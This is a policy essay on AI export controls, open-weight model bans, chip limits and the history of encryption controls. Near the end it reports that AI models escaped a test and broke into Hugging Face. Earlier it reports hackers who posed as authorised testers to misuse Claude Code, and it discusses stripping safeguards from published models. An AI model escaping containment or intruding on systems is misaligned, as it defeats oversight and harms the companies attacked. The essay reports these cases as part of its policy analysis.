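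The United States therefore has the most control over American closed-weight models, whose developers can already watch for misuse, and the least over Chinese open-weight models. The Chinese government is in a better position to stop those before release. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) suspected in July that it would soon want to, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model. The October draft doesn't support that suspicion so far, since it would license open releases automatically.

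### Copying a model and running it

Copying a large model is much easier than running it. Take a model with 2 trillion parameters, the limit in China's draft, stored at one byte per parameter. The file is 2 terabytes. On a connection of 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes about four and a half hours:

(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

To run the model, a computer has to hold the whole file in fast memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes:

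2,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 14.2, so at least 15 chips

In practice that means 16 chips, because they usually come in servers of eight and need spare memory for the text they are processing.

A control on copying model weights has to work before the first copy gets out, because after that anyone with a good connection can make another overnight. Stealing the weights over such a connection takes four and a half hours, which is long enough for a developer to notice the theft in progress. The developer can extend that time to over 18 days by limiting outgoing traffic from the server to 10 megabits per second. Anthropic announced a limit of this kind for its own weights in 2025.

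Hardware controls exclude most hobbyists but not a determined group. Running one copy of the model takes 16 chips, which cost about $1,150 a day at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour. Rounding the weights to 4 bits halves the file, so the model fits on one server with eight chips. The November chip rule wouldn't stop such a group, because its threshold is equivalent to about 760 chips of this speed, roughly fifty times as many as one copy needs.

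Chip controls have much more effect on large services. The four-chip server described earlier handled 64 users at once with a smaller model. At that rate, a service with a million simultaneous users would need over 60,000 chips. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival's AI industry, but they won't stop a hacker from obtaining a published model.

### Keeping capabilities from rival states

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a Washington think tank, supports hardware controls. It calls computing power China's binding constraint and notes that Chinese founders blame export controls, rather than a shortage of money or engineers, for holding them back. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that they didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing competitive models. Chinese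 labs have adapted by making their methods more efficient.

DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against chip controls than it looks, because the first US limits still let the company buy very good chips. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with those limits. It is hard to measure how much the controls have delayed Chinese AI, since nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them. According to an essay in Just Security, controls may delay competitors but can no longer determine who leads in AI, which seems about right.

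The delay also depends on enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares two approaches to China, deal-making and strict enforcement of controls on chips and computing power, and describes a middle path as more likely.

Restricting access to American models is also meant to slow rivals by preventing distillation. How much this slows Chinese labs depends on how much of their progress comes from copying. Uren quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who didn't think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. Ball's view carries some weight because his employer would benefit from tighter limits. Uren also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks changes in training methods are making distillation less important.

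A rule based on nationality is also easy for spies to evade, because they can lie about their citizenship. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers had lied about who they were, posing as a security company doing authorised tests.

### Can people get the same capability elsewhere?

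A common objection to the June order is that it withheld something people could easily get elsewhere. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Michael Aaron Cody, 2026) argues that the order did little for national security because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. But GPT-5.5 is also an American closed-weight model, so the government could have restricted it too. Cody's example supports a wider order just as well as it supports no order at all. The objection is much stronger if an open-weight model has the same ability.

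Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used 70 short hacking tasks and some longer simulated attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) used three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at general ability and counted the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

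| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests of 2025 models | Hacking | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

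The December test is the most useful for judging the June order because it compares an open-weight model with Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI found that the two models performed comparably, though neither completed AISI's hardest network.

In the summer, the best open-weight models were still well behind. In the joint July test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step corporate attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best models used about 20 of them to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, but Kimi K3 never did.

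At the start of July, Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Chinese model matched Mythos on certain tasks, such as finding bugs. That is compatible with the July results, because finding a flaw is usually easier than building a working attack on it. Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable to find flaws, and Anthropic said an open-weight model could find the same ones. The objection was therefore plausible for the bypass that prompted the order. It was wrong about Mythos' full hacking ability in June, but largely right by November.

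These estimates are somewhat uncertain. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of benchmarks for all models, because a benchmark no longer shows a gap once most good models can pass it. AISI adds that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it didn't tune them for the tasks. On the other hand, these comparisons leave out any stronger models that developers haven't released.

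### Data and dependence

Restrictions can protect data fairly well if they apply to the service, as South Korea's action against DeepSeek did. Banning the model's weights adds little protection and could put data at greater risk, for instance if a hospital that was running the model on its own server had to send patient records to an outside company instead. Blocks on closed-weight models also put data at risk when they push people towards resellers who can read their prompts.

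A ban on weights also isn't a very precise way to reduce dependence. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the dependence comes from what Chinese companies sell alongside the free weights, much as Huawei did with telecoms equipment. If so, a government worried about being cut off should look first at contracts for hosting and support.

Outbound restrictions tend to make other countries more eager to avoid American suppliers. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access to AI keeps the United States ahead. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, called the suspension of Fable and Mythos an "own goal", according to Tech Brew. Whether that is fair depends on how many foreign customers leave, and no good public figure exists yet.

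### What a ban on open weights would involve

In July 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve the American lead (Forlini, 2026). It has not imposed one. *Where the Weight Lies*, an essay Meyers (2026) wrote with Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, examines what a ban on open weights would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology.

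A ban would first need to define what it covers. The Atlantic Council asks how it would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on local servers, to a version that an American start-up has improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. A list of forbidden files wouldn't work, because changing a single parameter produces a different file. The rule would have to cover models derived from a banned one, as the Senate's draft defence bill does, and enforcing it would require proving where a renamed model came from.

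Ordering download sites and cloud companies to restrict access to a model would probably stop large firms and most ordinary users from using it, but these are mostly not the people planning attacks.

The effect on sovereignty would depend on whether other countries joined the ban. If they didn't, their companies could keep using models that Americans couldn't. If the United States pressed them to join, they would have even less control over their choice of technology.

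*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for all models, wherever they come from. This would leave harmless Chinese models alone and catch dangerous American ones. It wouldn't solve the problem of a foreign model that fails the test after its weights are public, although the government could still stop American hosts from offering it. Anthropic's position is fairly close to this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and considers those without dangerous capabilities a public good, according to SiliconANGLE.

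In a 2024 report, NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open model weights. It thought restrictions could make it harder for hostile states to build on American models, and might make biological weapons harder to produce, but would also reduce transparency. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

The report is now mainly of historical interest because the leading developers have changed. It named seven organisations that had released open weights, including Meta, Google and Mistral, and none was Chinese. An American rule could have covered most of them. The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so the same rule would mainly hold back the American alternatives that Congress wants.

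The risks are also easier to demonstrate than in 2024. CAISI now tests open-weight models for hacking ability, the kind of monitoring the report recommended. But the administration's voluntary pre-release review excludes these models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and the trade group Little Tech Association, according to Tech Policy Press.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Critics of AI export controls often compare them to American controls on encryption. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies shipped weaker versions abroad. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys elsewhere. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all would take 2^88 times as long for the American version. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke the 40-bit version in eight days.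 By early 1997, a Berkeley student needed three and a half hours to break a 40-bit key.

When US export rules limited the strength of encryption products, foreign companies sold stronger ones. A 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder controls in 1996. In January 2000, while lawsuits over the old rules were still going on, it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review.

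US export controls on encryption probably kept strong encryption out of a lot of ordinary foreign software for some years, which helped American intelligence agencies. But they also left lawful users less secure long after the controls ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many secure websites fall back on weak export-grade keys, which the sites' software still supported.

This history is a good argument against trying to recall published weights, but it applies less to closed-weight models. A few good programmers could write strong encryption from published papers, and any office computer could run it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so foreign substitutes for a new model take months to appear. Developers have also mostly managed to keep their closed weights, which are very large files. This weakens Cody's argument that control becomes unfeasible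 because a trained model is a file that people can send in seconds.

Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, so weakening it made everyone less safe. But a model that can write attacks may hurt other people, so keeping it from attackers for a few months can do some good. The value of that delay shrinks quickly because models become outdated much faster than encryption, so controls on the next model matter more than controls on the current one.

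### Is the delay worth the cost?

The strongest argument for controls is that a delay can have lasting benefits. If defenders use a strong closed-weight model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar, those repairs still help after the attackers catch up. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Cody reports that Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had found over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the June shutdown. A developer that delays a model unnecessarily can also still release it later, but it can't take back weights it has already published. This seems a good reason to let a government briefly delay the public release of an unusually dangerous model's weights.

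The June order did poorly by this standard, because it took Mythos 5 away from the defenders too. They lost 14 days of the four to seven months they had to prepare, or 7% to 12%. The order delayed attackers by at most 18 days, and only those who could have got past the safeguards and had no equally good tool. The government might have known about a more serious threat, but on the public evidence the security benefit was small and may have been negative.

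Export controls also miss domestic attackers, since an American criminal can misuse a model without exporting anything. Another essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would do little about misuse at home, and would destroy open access by requiring developers to check who their users are.

Badly drafted rules can also restrict defenders' ordinary work. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 countries, added software for breaking into computers to their control lists. As Cody recounts, the definitions were so vague that they covered penetration testing, in which security experts look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. The Commerce Department withdrew its first proposed rule after researchers and companies objected.

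A ban on Chinese weights would clearly have done harm in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the American company behind the download site. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed-weight models, but their safeguards interfered because the models' developers couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. It then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Uren, Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days.

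Developers could avoid part of this problem by giving vetted security teams access to models with fewer safeguards, as Glasswing does. But companies would need approval before an attack, because they can't wait for it while someone is inside their network, and smaller firms may never be approved. Even an approved company would have to send the attacker's code, and possibly its own sensitive data, to an outside provider, whereas Hugging Face could keep all of it in-house with GLM-5.2.
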